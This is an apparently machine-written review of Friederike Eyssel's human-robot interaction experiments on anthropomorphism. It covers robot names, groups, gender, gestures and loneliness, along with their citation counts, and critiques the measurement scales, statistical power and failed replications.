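# Friederike Eyssel's Research on Anthropomorphism: Its Influence and the Criticism of Its Methods

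## Eyssel's main experiments and how often they are cited

Friederike Eyssel is a social psychologist at Bielefeld University in Germany who runs experiments on how people judge robots. This work is part of human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people perceive, use and respond to robots. Eyssel mainly studies anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. In most of the experiments, Eyssel changes one or two details about a single robot and tests whether people then see it as more or less humanlike.

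Eyssel studied prejudice before she studied robots. After completing her doctorate at Bielefeld in 2007, she joined a research training group on hostility towards social groups. There, according to Bielefeld University's *Prof. Dr. Friederike A. Eyssel*, she became interested in dehumanization, which means denying people or groups qualities considered essentially human. She also took up the reverse question of why people attribute those qualities to things that are not human. In 2009 she became a junior professor at the university's centre for cognitive interaction technology, and since 2015 she has been professor of applied social psychology and gender research. Alongside her work on robots, she has continued to publish on sexism, sexual violence and the objectification of people.

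The experiments borrow two terms from research on prejudice. An in-group is a group a person belongs to, and an out-group is one the person does not belong to. People tend to favour their in-group, and earlier studies had found that they also tend to see members of some out-groups as less than fully human. Eyssel expected group labels to have the same effect on how human a robot seems. To measure this, the experimenters often used mind attribution, the judgment that something can think, plan or feel, which researchers usually measure with rating scales.

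### Armin and Arman

*Social categorization of social robots* (Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt, 2012) describes an experiment with 78 German students, who volunteered believing they were helping improve the prototype of a social robot, a robot built to interact with people. They all saw the same pictures. Half read that the robot was named Armin, a typical German first name, and that its developers worked in Germany. The rest read that it was named Arman, a typical Turkish name, and came from a Turkish university. Turks are the largest minority group in Germany (Jarrett, 2012, *Robot prejudice*), so the students would have recognised at once that the Turkish label marked an out-group.

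The students then rated the robot's design and how much they anthropomorphized it (including mind attribution and warmth), and reported how close they felt to it and whether they would want contact with it. Since the pictures were the same and the experimenters assigned the labels at random, any difference between the two groups' average ratings must come from the label or from chance.

The students who read about Armin gave the robot higher ratings throughout. They thought it warmer and better designed, attributed more mind to it, felt closer to it and were more willing to live with it. It is not very surprising that people prefer a product from their own group, and the abstract of *Social categorization of social robots* instead emphasizes that the students also anthropomorphized the in-group robot more strongly. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt also suggested that a company selling one robot in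 several countries might give it a local name in each.

The robot's name and place of development changed together, so either could have caused the difference in ratings. Because all the participants were German, the ratings could also reflect either in-group favouritism or a general belief that German engineering is better. Both would lead German students to prefer Armin, whereas Turkish students should prefer Arman in the first case and might well prefer Armin in the second. The belief about engineering explains the design ratings more easily than the warmth ratings, though a good opinion of the machine's design could also make it seem warmer. Jarrett added that the experimenters did not separately measure how prejudiced each student was towards Turkish people, so it is unknown whether students without such prejudice would have rated the robots alike.

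### Arbitrary groups

An experiment with the small humanoid robot NAO avoids the problem of national reputation by using what social psychologists call "minimal groups", which are formed on an arbitrary basis and have no history or reason for pride. In *Minimal group*, Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2011) presented NAO to 45 participants as a member of either their own group or the other one. Participants who shared a group with NAO evaluated it more positively and anthropomorphized it more. They were also more willing to interact with robots in general, which suggests that the label changed more than their opinion of NAO. Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2013) published the journal version as *When a robot's group membership matters*.

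This experiment makes the in-group explanation of the Armin result more plausible, because beliefs about German or Turkish engineers cannot explain why people prefer a robot on their own arbitrary team. However, the sample was small, with 45 people divided between two conditions.

### Gendered faces and voices

People also categorize each other by gender within moments, and in 2012 Eyssel and the robot researcher Frank Hegel tested whether they do the same with robots. According to Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot*, 30 male and 30 female students evaluated what the experimenters called "modern technologies of the future". The students looked at pictures of robot heads that were identical except that one version had longer hair and slightly curved lips, and the other had shorter hair and straight lips. They then judged how far each of 24 traits applied. Twelve concerned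 agency, such as "assertive" and "dominant".

The students took the short-haired robot to be male. As Mind Hacks' *sexism affects robots* (2012) reports, they also saw it as more assertive, dominant, determined and authoritative, gave it technical tasks, and preferred its help with mathematical ones. The long-haired version scored higher on stereotypically female traits such as warmth. These are effects of hair and lips together, although later papers often attribute them to hair length. A curved mouth might suggest warmth regardless of hair length.

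In the voice experiment, *If you sound like me, you must be more human* (also 2012), Eyssel and several co-authors varied whether the robot's voice was male or female and whether it sounded human or mechanical. Participants accepted a robot of their own gender more readily. They also felt closer to it and anthropomorphized it more when its voice sounded human. Gender worked much as nationality did with Armin, in that the match between robot and rater mattered as well as the robot's own features.

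### Gestures in a kitchen

The students saw Armin and the gendered heads only in pictures. In *To Err is Human(-like)*, Salem, Eyssel and colleagues (2013) put people in a room with a working robot. Their 62 participants, aged 20 to 61, each spent about five minutes in a mock kitchen with a Honda humanoid that had no visible facial features. In the scenario, the participant was helping a friend move house and had to put away nine kitchen items, and the robot explained where each one went. An experimenter in the next room triggered each instruction in a fixed sequence when the participant was ready.

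The spoken instructions were identical for everyone. What differed was the robot's body:

- In the speech-only condition it did not move at all.
- In the matching condition it made 21 gestures that fitted the words, for example pointing up while telling the participant to put something up there.
- In the partly mismatched condition it also made 21 gestures, but eleven of them did not fit, so that it might say "up" and point down.

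Afterwards the participants filled in a questionnaire with five-point scales. The humanlikeness score was the average rating on ten traits, among them "curious", "friendly" and "nervous". Salem and colleagues took these traits from research on dehumanization, in which denying them to a person counts as treating that person like a machine. They reversed this reasoning and counted attributing the traits to a machine as anthropomorphism.

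| Average result | Speech only | Matching gestures | Partly mismatched gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness (1 to 5) | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Likability (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
| Would like to live with the robot (1 to 5) | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Items not put in the right place | 2.78% | 2.65% | 11.12% |

The robot whose gestures partly mismatched its speech scored highest on every rating, even though people working with it made about four times as many mistakes. Salem and colleagues had predicted that a gesturing robot would score higher than a motionless one, whether or not its gestures matched its speech. They report in the abstract that the results confirmed their predictions, but the detailed comparisons support a narrower claim. On humanlikeness, only the partly mismatched robot differed from the speech-only robot by a statistically significant margin, one that chance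 alone would rarely produce. Matching gestures added 0.17 of a point, which was not significant. Salem and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, but a reader who stops at the abstract will think that gestures in general make a robot seem human.

They offer two explanations. Unpredictable behaviour may push people to look for intentions behind it, because treating a thing as if it had a mind is one way to make sense of it. Several participants in the mismatched condition did approach the experimenter afterwards to call the robot "cheeky" or complain that it was trying to fool them. Alternatively, mistakes may simply look human. The experiment was not designed to decide between these explanations and does not do so.

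Even the highest average humanlikeness score, 2.55, was below the middle of the scale. On average, participants disagreed that the robot had these human traits, but they disagreed less when it pointed the wrong way. "Anthropomorphized more" in this experiment means a shift of roughly half a point between groups, which doesn't require that any participant believed the robot was curious or nervous.

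### Citation counts

These are well-known papers in HRI. Exaly's *Friederike Eyssel* (2024), an automatically compiled index dated 1 February 2024, credits her with 2,670 citations across 50 papers. Its figures for the experiments above, and for one other paper, are these:

| Paper | Published | Citations on 1 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and gender analysis in research (*Nature*) | 2019 | 336 |
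| Gendered robot faces | 2012 | 332 |
| Robot gestures | 2013 | 273 |
| Armin and Arman | 2012 | 216 |
| Robot voices | 2012 | 177 |
| NAO and arbitrary groups | 2013 | 80 |

In her most cited paper, Eyssel and four co-authors, including Cara Tannenbaum and Londa Schiebinger, argue that scientists and engineers should take sex and gender into account when they design research. The total of 2,670 citations overstates her influence on robot psychology because it includes 336 for this paper and smaller numbers for papers on sexist humour and the sound of people's voices. The five experiments together have 1,078 citations, about two fifths of the total.

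Citation counts differ widely between databases. Exaly lists 216 citations for the Armin paper, while the university's own record, which draws on the life-sciences database Europe PMC, lists 6, the latest from 2019. Most of the gap is probably due to coverage, since much HRI research appears in engineering journals and conference proceedings that are mostly outside the scope of a life-sciences database. The university's record also seems to have stopped adding citations some years before the Exaly count.

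Indexes also differ in what they count as a citation. Rankless' *Frank Hegel*, a 2025 page about Eyssel's co-author on the gender study, uses OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and reports 610 citations for 8 papers. It counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited. Other causes of error it lists are incomplete records, confusion between authors with similar names, uneven coverage of journals and slow updates. Figures within a single index can also be inconsistent. The citation counts for the 50 entries on the Exaly list add up to 2,549, which is 121 short of the total printed above them, possibly because that total covers 60 documents.

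So these citation counts are reliable only to an order of magnitude. The Exaly numbers are also almost three years old, and the true counts will have risen since.

### Who reused the designs

A paper counts as one citation whether it reports another team's rerun of the experiment with new participants or only gives a name in brackets after a general statement.

Researchers still use the gender design. Grassini and Guidi (2026), with Oronzo Parlangeli, showed 329 online participants a picture of either a masculine or a feminine robot. They had generated the pictures with an image model and checked in a pre-test that the two differed in perceived gender but not in perceived age or human likeness. The picture came with a stereotypically masculine personality description ("decisive", "self-confident"), a stereotypically feminine one ("gentle", "kind"), or none. Participants then judged how suitable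 the robot was for masculine tasks, such as repairing a bike or guarding a home, and for feminine tasks, such as caring for a child or preparing meals. They rated the masculine-looking robot as more suitable for the masculine tasks, as in 2012, but the robot's looks made no difference for the feminine tasks. The personality description was a new factor, and participants anthropomorphized the robot more when the described personality matched its apparent gender.

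Other researchers have developed the nationality design by separating factors that were combined in Armin and Arman. In *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception* (2019), Nicolas Spatola and colleagues had people evaluate four robots of differing human likeness, varying the country of origin. They studied stereotypes about particular countries, especially how warm and competent people believe their inhabitants to be, rather than whether the robot came from the rater's own country. *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent* (2024) treats name, origin and accent as distinct cues to a robot's ethnic identity, and cites Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt for the idea that origin affects how much people anthropomorphize a robot.

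The largest change to the arbitrary-groups design has been in what researchers measure. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) assigned 81 participants in New Mexico to teams of two humans and two robots, all wearing coloured armbands. The teams competed at guessing prices. After each round, one player from the winning side set the volume of an unpleasant noise blast for each of the eight players, and no two players could get the same level. Participants heard beforehand that the noise was about as unpleasant for the robots as for the humans. They favoured their own side so strongly that they treated robot teammates better than human opponents. Fraune had developed the noise measure in her own earlier studies, so she was not copying the NAO experiment, but she used the same basic manipulation and recorded behaviour as well as ratings. *The black sheep effect*, a 2019 paper by another team,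 uses in-group bias towards a robot as its starting condition. Its first experiment aims to produce the bias so that the second can test whether people turn against a robot on their own side that behaves badly.

Barfield, for example, cites Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt in passing in a conference paper that proposes a layered model of how people react to robots. Their paper is one of five references for the statement that people anthropomorphize robots and may respond with bias to one whose attributes differ from their own. The citation is reasonable, but it involves no new participants and no new test of whether a Turkish name makes a robot seem less human.

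## What the ratings of a robot's mind measure

Eyssel measured people's impressions of robots with questionnaires she adapted from research on how people judge one another. Because she did not invent these scales, she cannot take credit for every later study that asks people to rate a machine's mind. The origin of the scales also affects what the ratings mean. Psychologists designed them to detect differences in how people see other people, whose minds nobody doubts, whereas most participants presumably start by assuming that a robot has no mind.

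### Where the scales came from

In 2007, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed a widely used division of perceived mind. They had people compare characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot, on mental capacities such as feeling pain and making plans. The answers fell along two dimensions, which they named experience (emotions and desires) and agency (thinking and planning). Someone may attribute agency without experience, for example by thinking that a chess computer plans its moves without thinking that it feels disappointed when it loses.

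Nick Haslam, a psychologist who studies dehumanization, divides humanness differently. As Salem and colleagues explain, his "uniquely human" traits involve refinement, civility and higher thought, while his "human nature" traits involve emotion, warmth, desire and openness. The human nature traits distinguish people from machines, which made them the obvious choice for rating robots.

In the kitchen experiment with the gesturing robot, the ten traits behind the humanlikeness score were curious, friendly, fun-loving, sociable, trusting, aggressive, distractible, impatient, jealous and nervous. Participants rated each from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The score is the average of these ratings, so a participant who gives the five pleasant traits a 3 and the five unpleasant ones a 1 gets the same score as one who gives all ten a 2.

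The warmth ratings in *Social categorization of social robots*, the Armin paper, come from research on how people form impressions of other people and groups. Eyssel and her co-authors acknowledged such borrowing. Salem and colleagues, for example, write of "adapting" measures from research on human nature and present this as a new option for robotics. Roboticists already had their own scales, including the questionnaire now known as Godspeed, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, a year before Eyssel's first robot experiments. It covers anthropomorphism, likeability and perceived intelligence, among other things.

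### How the measures spread

*Mental State Attribution to Robots*, a 2022 systematic review by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, found that psychologists, neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers had all studied how people attribute mental states to robots, and that their descriptions, theories and methods differed considerably. *Interactions With Robots*, Broadbent's 2017 review for psychologists, covers mind perception and anthropomorphism in separate, adjacent sections.

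Researchers also apply agency and experience to AI more generally. *Mind-Reading Machines*, by Grundke, Stein and Appel, uses the two dimensions to compare people's reactions to robots that detect a user's thoughts with their reactions to robots that detect emotions. The division of the mind into agency and experience comes from Gray, Gray and Wegner. Their original survey included a robot, so later researchers could have taken the idea directly from them rather than from Eyssel.

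Her influence is easier to trace with the human-nature traits. Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues took the Japanese version of the scale used in *Model of dual anthropomorphism* (2018) from a 2013 paper by Kamide, Eyssel and Arai, which builds on Haslam's work. Eyssel also co-wrote the 2018 paper, so in this case the scale moved between countries within one network of collaborators. She has also studied anthropomorphism in conversational AI. Bielefeld University's list of her publications includes a 2021 paper with Merel Keijsers and Bartneck on how a chatbot's humanlikeness relates to users' abuse of it.

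### Belief and liking

Much research on how people see robots' minds draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. People can take this stance toward a robot without thinking that the beliefs exist. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that few HRI experiments explicitly set out to study whether people believe a robot's mind is real. Datteri suggests this may be because researchers do not find the question very important, since on one reading Dennett himself regarded talk of beliefs as only a useful tool.

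People can talk about the same robot as if it were alive and also as a machine. Broadbent describes how rest-home residents, in conversations with Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, spoke of it as feeling cold or having a rumbling tummy, but also as an artificial object. Similarly, a participant who agrees that a robot is "curious" may mean that it has an inner life, or only that it behaved as a curious person would, and the rating is the same either way.

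The rating may also be the same if the participant simply likes the robot. The same difficulty arises when researchers use such traits to study how people see each other. If a questionnaire lists mostly desirable human traits, a low rating for an out-group could reflect plain dislike. Including undesirable human traits such as "jealous" helps researchers distinguish dislike from seeing the group's members as less than fully human. Someone who merely dislikes the group should attribute more of these undesirable traits to it, while someone who sees its members as less than fully human should attribute fewer human traits to them, whether desirable or undesirable.

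The students may have rated Armin higher on everything from warmth to design because they liked that robot more. Liking and humanlikeness also rose together in the kitchen experiment. Salem and colleagues even describe likability, closeness and the wish for future contact as further ways to assess anthropomorphism. If liking a robot counts as anthropomorphizing it, researchers cannot find that people liked it more without also anthropomorphizing it more.

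Still, liking can't be the whole explanation for the kitchen ratings. On average, participants who met the motionless robot rated it above the midpoint of the scale for likability but below the midpoint for humanlikeness, so they could like a machine while denying it human traits. Half of the ten traits are also unpleasant, yet the ten ratings were fairly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.78. (This statistic approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others.) If participants had only been expressing approval, those who rated the robot as friendlier should have rated it as less aggressive and jealous, which would have lowered alpha. However, some participants may just agree with statements more readily than others, which would raise alpha.

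Evidence from other laboratories also indicates that attributing a mind to a machine is different from liking it. According to Grundke and colleagues, earlier research found that people thought machines with experience were eerier than machines with agency and accepted them less. A machine can therefore be less welcome because it seems to feel. Eyssel's group experiments could have tested this difference directly by reporting the unpleasant traits separately. If students had also rated the in-group robot as more jealous and impatient, favouritism would have been a poor explanation of the ratings.

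### Automatic and deliberate answers

A questionnaire also gives people time to think, and their considered answer may differ from their first reaction. The communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rate a computer's performance higher when they give the rating on that same computer than when they give it on another one, as though they were being polite to it. Yet the participants, who were experienced computer users, denied thinking of computers as human. Nass concluded that treating a machine socially is different from anthropomorphizing it.

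Eyssel and her collaborators have explored this gap by adding other measures. In the 2013 version of the NAO study, Kuchenbrandt and colleagues included an implicit measure, which does not ask people for their opinion directly. The most ambitious attempt is a 2018 experiment by Złotowski and colleagues, who proposed that Nass's participants did anthropomorphize computers, but automatically. On this view, implicit anthropomorphism is fast and intuitive, while explicit anthropomorphism comes from deliberate thought, and the two can differ.

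Their 40 participants were Japanese undergraduates. Each spent about five minutes hosting a version of the quiz show "Jeopardy!" with a single contestant, a machine-like robot with a head and arms called Robovie R2. An assistant in the next room controlled the robot, which always got three questions right and two wrong. The experimenters varied two things:

- **Emotion.** For half the participants, the robot reacted to its results with exclamations such as "Yippee" or "Ohh" and with fitting gestures. For the other half it said the Japanese for "I understand" and moved its hands at random.
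- **Motivation to think.** After the game, the experimenters told half the participants that they would have to explain their questionnaire answers, and told the other half that the answers would be anonymous.

At the end of the game, the robot asked each participant to rate its performance from 1 to 100, a test of politeness like those Nass used. Participants then completed an implicit measure. A picture of a robot appeared on a screen for a tenth of a second, followed by the silhouette of a person or an object, and they had half a second to say which it was. If Robovie automatically made people think of humans, they should have been better at recognising human silhouettes after seeing it. Finally, participants filled in the questionnaires, which included the human-nature traits.

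Złotowski and colleagues predicted that the emotional robot would score higher on both the questionnaires and the silhouette task, and that having to explain one's answers would affect only the questionnaires. They also predicted that the politeness ratings would correlate with the silhouette task but not with the questionnaires. The results supported neither hypothesis. The emotional robot got higher human-nature ratings (3.70 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and higher marks for its performance (72.6 against 63.9), even though it had answered equally well. But emotion had no significant effect on the silhouette task, and the instruction about explaining answers had none on any measure. The silhouette results correlated weakly and negatively with all the other measures.

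The dual model came from a further analysis. Among the 20 participants who expected anonymity, those who attributed more human nature to the robot also rated its performance higher. The 20 who expected to explain themselves showed no such relationship. Złotowski and colleagues infer that people who have no reason to think hard report their automatic impression even on a questionnaire, while people who expect to justify themselves report a considered one. On this account, the politeness rating reflects the automatic impression in both groups, so it matches the questionnaire only in the group that expected anonymity.

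This reading is ingenious, but the evidence for it is thin. Złotowski and colleagues found a significant relationship in one group of 20 and none in the other, but did not report testing whether the two relationships differed. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that the difference would not have been significant. The model also fits poorly with their finding that the robot's emotions changed the politeness ratings, because it treats those ratings as dependent on implicit anthropomorphism, which it assumes is hard to change. Złotowski and colleagues suggest that people may hold several implicit impressions at once, which could be true but would make the model difficult to refute. They also question whether the silhouette task measured anthropomorphism at all, and call for validated indirect measures.

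In the earlier experiments, no one is reported to have told the students who rated Armin, or the people in the mock kitchen, that they would have to defend their answers. If the model is right, their ratings mostly record a first impression, which is still worth knowing about, rather than a belief that the robot has a mind. Bielefeld University also lists a 2021 paper by Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel that continues this line of work, on whether implicit and explicit perception of a robot's mind affect its perceived right to protection.

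### Mixed feelings behind a neutral rating

A rating in the middle of a scale can mean that a person has either no strong feelings or strong but conflicting ones. In *Let's not be indifferent about robots* (2021), Stapels and Eyssel compared attitudes towards robots with attitudes towards staplers. They expected people to be indifferent to staplers and strongly conflicted about robots, and expected a scale from negative to positive not to show the difference.

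They recruited 50 people on the Bielefeld campus and excluded five who failed an attention check, which left 45, nearly all of them students. Each participant rated both "robots" and "staplers" as words, without pictures. Besides the usual scale from negative to positive, they answered questions about mixed feelings, and rated the good and bad sides of each object separately. From these separate ratings, Stapels and Eyssel calculated what they call objective ambivalence:

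(P + N) / 2 − |P − N|

P is the positive rating and N the negative one. Someone who rates both an object's good side and its bad side 8 gets an ambivalence score of 8. Two ratings of 2 give a score of 2, and ratings of 8 and 2 give −1. The score is therefore high only when both feelings are strong.

| Average result | Robots | Staplers |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive (1 to 9) | 5.89 | 5.80 |
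| Reported mixed feelings (1 to 9) | 5.70 | 2.99 |
| Objective ambivalence (calculated) | 4.31 | 2.34 |
| Boring to exciting (1 to 9) | 6.24 | 3.53 |

Robots and staplers received equivalent ratings on the ordinary scale, where Stapels and Eyssel had defined equivalence as a difference of less than one point. Ratings of mixed feelings differed widely, with an effect size (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) of 1.41. The effect on objective ambivalence was 0.50, which Stapels and Eyssel call large, though it is medium by the usual convention. They had registered four predictions in advance, and the results matched all of them.

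The last row is weaker evidence than the others. The paper attributes the higher excitement to inner conflict, but robots are more exciting than staplers for many other reasons. The main finding doesn't depend on this row, and a much larger survey cited in the paper also supports it. Among 1,146 Japanese and European respondents, positive and negative attitudes towards robots correlated only weakly (0.21), and among the 1,000 Japanese respondents they did not correlate at all.

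The experiment concerned attitudes, and its participants did not judge whether a robot has a mind. But some humanlikeness scales have the same form. On one used in the 2018 quiz experiment, participants placed Robovie between opposites such as "inanimate" and "living". A participant who thought Robovie was obviously a machine but still seemed alive could only mark a point in between, just like a participant with no impression either way. Stapels and Eyssel recommend splitting such items in two so people can rate each side separately. They applied this advice to the likeability items in Godspeed, and it would work just as well for humanlikeness.

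They have since followed up the attitude findings. *Robocalypse?*, also from 2021, examines how a robot's autonomy contributes to ambivalence. In 2024 they published a study that tracked participants' mouse movements, a method they had recommended in the stapler paper for studying how people decide when they feel torn.

### Different scales under one name

Even Eyssel's own papers do not use the word "humanlikeness" consistently:

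| Experiment | What participants rated | Name of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, 2013 | Ten human-nature traits, from 1 to 5 | Humanlikeness |
| Quiz, 2018 | Human-nature traits, from 1 to 7 | Human nature, a direct measure of anthropomorphism |
| Quiz, 2018 | Pairs of opposites such as "inanimate" and "living", from 1 to 5 | Humanlikeness |

The choice of scale can change whether a study finds that emotion makes a robot more humanlike. In the quiz experiment, the emotional robot scored significantly higher on human-nature traits but not on the pairs of opposites. Złotowski and colleagues also dropped "nervous" from the trait list because the other nine items were more consistent without it, whereas Salem and colleagues had kept all ten. Such adjustments are common and defensible, but they mean that a score of 2.55 from the kitchen experiment cannot be compared directly with a 3.70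 from the quiz.

The whole field has this problem. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) notes that HRI researchers use various terms and constructs for attributing humanlike properties to robots. *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024) calls the existing terminology extensive and inconsistent, and in it experts from several disciplines propose a shared vocabulary. There is still no standard questionnaire for measuring the attribution of a mind to a robot, and many existing ones treat it as part of a general tendency to anthropomorphize.

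Agreeing on a questionnaire would not be enough if its items make little sense for robots. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) report in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* that participants marked items on trust scales as not applicable to robots when given the option. Most questionnaires don't offer that option. On the human-nature scale, a person who thinks this particular robot is not jealous and a person who thinks no robot could be jealous will probably both choose "strongly disagree".

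Eyssel's most direct call for better instruments also concerns trust. In *Measuring trust in HRI* (2024), Lacroix, Wullenkord and Eyssel review the questionnaires and behavioural tests in use, describe their limitations and ask researchers to develop and validate new ones. The paper is a short workshop contribution, and she has not published an equivalent call for mind attribution. But the scales she brought into robotics need the same scrutiny, since a scale that psychologists have validated for judgments of people still has to be validated for judgments of machines.

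## Small samples and attempts at replication

Results from even a good questionnaire are unreliable if too few people fill it in. Any two groups of students will differ a little in their average ratings by chance, and these differences tend to be larger when the groups are small. Researchers plan for this using statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. They conventionally aim for at least 80%.

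### What 78 students could show

In the Armin and Arman experiment, 39 students read about each robot. To calculate its power, one has to assume how large the true effect of the label is, and nobody knows that. A common benchmark is the average effect in social psychology. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, cite a survey of a century of research that put this average at a correlation of r = 0.21. For two equal groups, this converts to an effect size of

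d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.42 / 0.978 ≈ 0.43

With n people in each group, the test statistic t will on average be about d × √(n/2), which here is 0.43 × √19.5, or 1.90. That is just short of the 1.99 needed for significance at the usual 5% level, so the experiment would detect the effect only 47% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 86 people per group, or 172 in all.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed effect:

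| True effect (d) | Power with 39 per group | People per group needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 14% | 394 |
| 0.43 | 47% | 86 |
| 0.50 | 59% | 64 |
| 0.80 | 94% | 26 |

Low power also distorts significant results. With 39 people per group, an observed difference must be about d = 0.45 or larger to be significant. If the true effect were 0.43, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it, and these results would average about 0.6. Statisticians call this overestimation the "winner's curse".

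The Armin finding may still be true, even if the experiment had only modest power. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt did get significant differences, and a national label may have a larger effect than the social-psychology average, in which case 78 students were enough. But low power makes a single significant result less convincing. If half of all the hypotheses researchers test were true, about one in 17 significant results would be a false positive at 80% power, and about one in ten at 47% power.

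The same 78 students gave the ratings on every measure, so Armin's higher ratings on each one do not independently confirm the result. If the students assigned to Armin happened to be fonder of robots, all of Armin's averages would have risen.

The NAO experiment with arbitrary groups had only 45 participants. On the same assumption, its power was about 29%, and a difference had to reach about d = 0.60 to be significant. A small sample isn't always a weakness, though. The comparison of robots with staplers also had 45 participants, but each rated both objects. The difference in mixed feelings was very large (1.41), and a study of that design would almost never miss an effect of that size.

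### Sample sizes and failed replications in HRI

By the standards of HRI, 78 is a large sample. To judge how far the field's results can be trusted, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara examined nine recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies on one topic. Several of these reported the median number of participants per study:

| Topic of the meta-analysis | Median sample |
|---|---|
| Personal space around robots | 37 |
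| Children's trust in robots | 29 |
| Design of robots for work | 22 |
| The "uncanny valley" (unease at robots that look almost human) | 21 |

These are totals, so a study that compared two groups had about half as many people in each. In a fifth meta-analysis, on cognitive training with robots, about three quarters of the studies had fewer than 20 participants. The 49 uncanny-valley studies averaged 73 participants each (3,556 in total), but a few large studies raised that average. Most of the meta-analyses also found that effects in HRI were small to moderate, and effects of that size are the hardest to detect with small samples.

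The meta-analyses also reported missing statistical details, vague definitions and unvalidated questionnaires. *Crisis Ahead?* criticizes the field and doesn't single out Eyssel. It acknowledges that its approach is indirect, because it infers from researchers' methods that many findings may not replicate.

Researchers can test this directly through replication, either by repeating a study as closely as possible (direct replication) or by testing the same hypothesis with another method (conceptual replication). The clearest case in the review comes from Ullman and colleagues, who doubted one of their own studies because it had only 42 participants. They repeated it with the same robot and 200 people, with a different robot and 140 people, and online with 396. All three attempts failed to reproduce most of the original results, and the researchers concluded that their main finding had been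 a false positive.

Two other failed replications in the review are harder to interpret. One team used a humanoid robot to test whether people give a machine flattering answers, as Nass had reported for computers, and found no significant effect among 107 participants. The change from computer to robot could explain the result, although the team had expected a robot to strengthen the effect. The other team replaced a physical robot with one in virtual reality and had only 38 participants, too few to determine whether the original finding was false or the sample was unlucky.

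Eyssel's work depends on carrying effects over from research on people to research on robots, which is risky if the original effects are unreliable. Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, warn roboticists against treating textbook effects from psychology as settled, after twice failing to show that a human observer changes how well people perform a task. Their first attempt, however, had only 45 participants, so it too suffered from a small sample, and they never reached their planned experiments with robots.

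### Loneliness and the human robot

Eyssel has retested one of her own findings. In a two-page conference paper, *Loneliness makes the heart grow fonder (of robots)*, Eyssel and Reich (2013) reported that people who had recalled being lonely or excluded attributed more mind and human traits to a humanoid robot than people who had recalled something neutral. The hypothesis came from the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, who argued that people who lack human company compensate by seeing humanlike qualities in animals and gadgets.

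In spring 2020, Penner and Eyssel (2022), in *Germ-Free Robotic Friends*, ran a similar experiment online. They registered their hypotheses, sample size and exclusion rules in advance. After excluding 112 people under those rules, they had 138 participants, whom they had assigned at random to write about one of three things:

- an occasion when others had excluded them
- a pleasant time with someone close
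- what they had done the day before

The participants then looked at a picture of NAO, imagined talking to it and rated it. The writing task worked, because those who wrote about exclusion reported feeling more excluded (4.98 on a seven-point scale) than those who wrote about the previous day (2.68). But what they wrote about made no significant difference to how much agency, experience or warmth they attributed to the robot, or to how willing they were to tell it about themselves.

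Penner and Eyssel acknowledge that this differs from the 2013 result. They suggest that recalling exclusion may be too weak a manipulation, and that people may not reach out to a robot they don't expect to meet. The first explanation is not very persuasive, because the 2013 experiment also relied on recall and the 2020 participants did feel excluded. The second is plausible, and Penner and Eyssel had planned a laboratory study before the pandemic prevented it.

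Their null result is not decisive either. They planned for 95% power, but for a joint test of three groups on five measures. A single comparison, such as agency ratings in the exclusion group (43 people) and the control group (48), had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of average size for social psychology. The experiment therefore makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

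Penner and Eyssel put more weight on a further analysis. Participants who said they had become lonelier since the pandemic began attributed more agency to NAO (r = 0.22) and looked forward more to talking to it (r = 0.28). Those who had already been lonely before the pandemic saw it as less warm (r = −0.20). Penner and Eyssel's interpretation is that situational loneliness pushes people to reconnect, while chronic loneliness makes them wary. The distinction is sensible, but it rests on exploratory correlations. With four measures of loneliness or exclusion and about 14 outcomes, two or three of the 56 correlations should have reached significance by chance. Eleven did, more than chance would usually produce, but the measures overlap, and it is hard to say which of the eleven would replicate.

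Other researchers have found the opposite pattern. *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three studies in China by Jianning Dang and Li Liu. In the first, 299 adults recalled feeling connected to others, recalled feeling disconnected, or were in a control group. They then watched a man knock over a robot and judged how capable it was of thinking, feeling pain or having free will. Those who had recalled feeling connected attributed more humanlike qualities to the robot, while those who had recalled feeling disconnected did not differ from the control group. Dang and Liu argue that feeling connected makes people more interested in social contact, including with robots.

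That result conflicts with the earlier *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci, 2016), which found that lonelier people anthropomorphized more, but that reminding people of a close relationship made them anthropomorphize less. The study's materials included gadgets such as an alarm clock that runs away from the sleeper, so the effects may depend on the object.

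| Study | Effect of recalling exclusion or disconnection | Effect of recalling closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Eyssel and Reich | More anthropomorphism | Not tested |
| Bartz and colleagues | Measured loneliness instead: lonelier people anthropomorphized more | Less anthropomorphism |
| Penner and Eyssel | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Dang and Liu, first study | No significant difference | More anthropomorphism |

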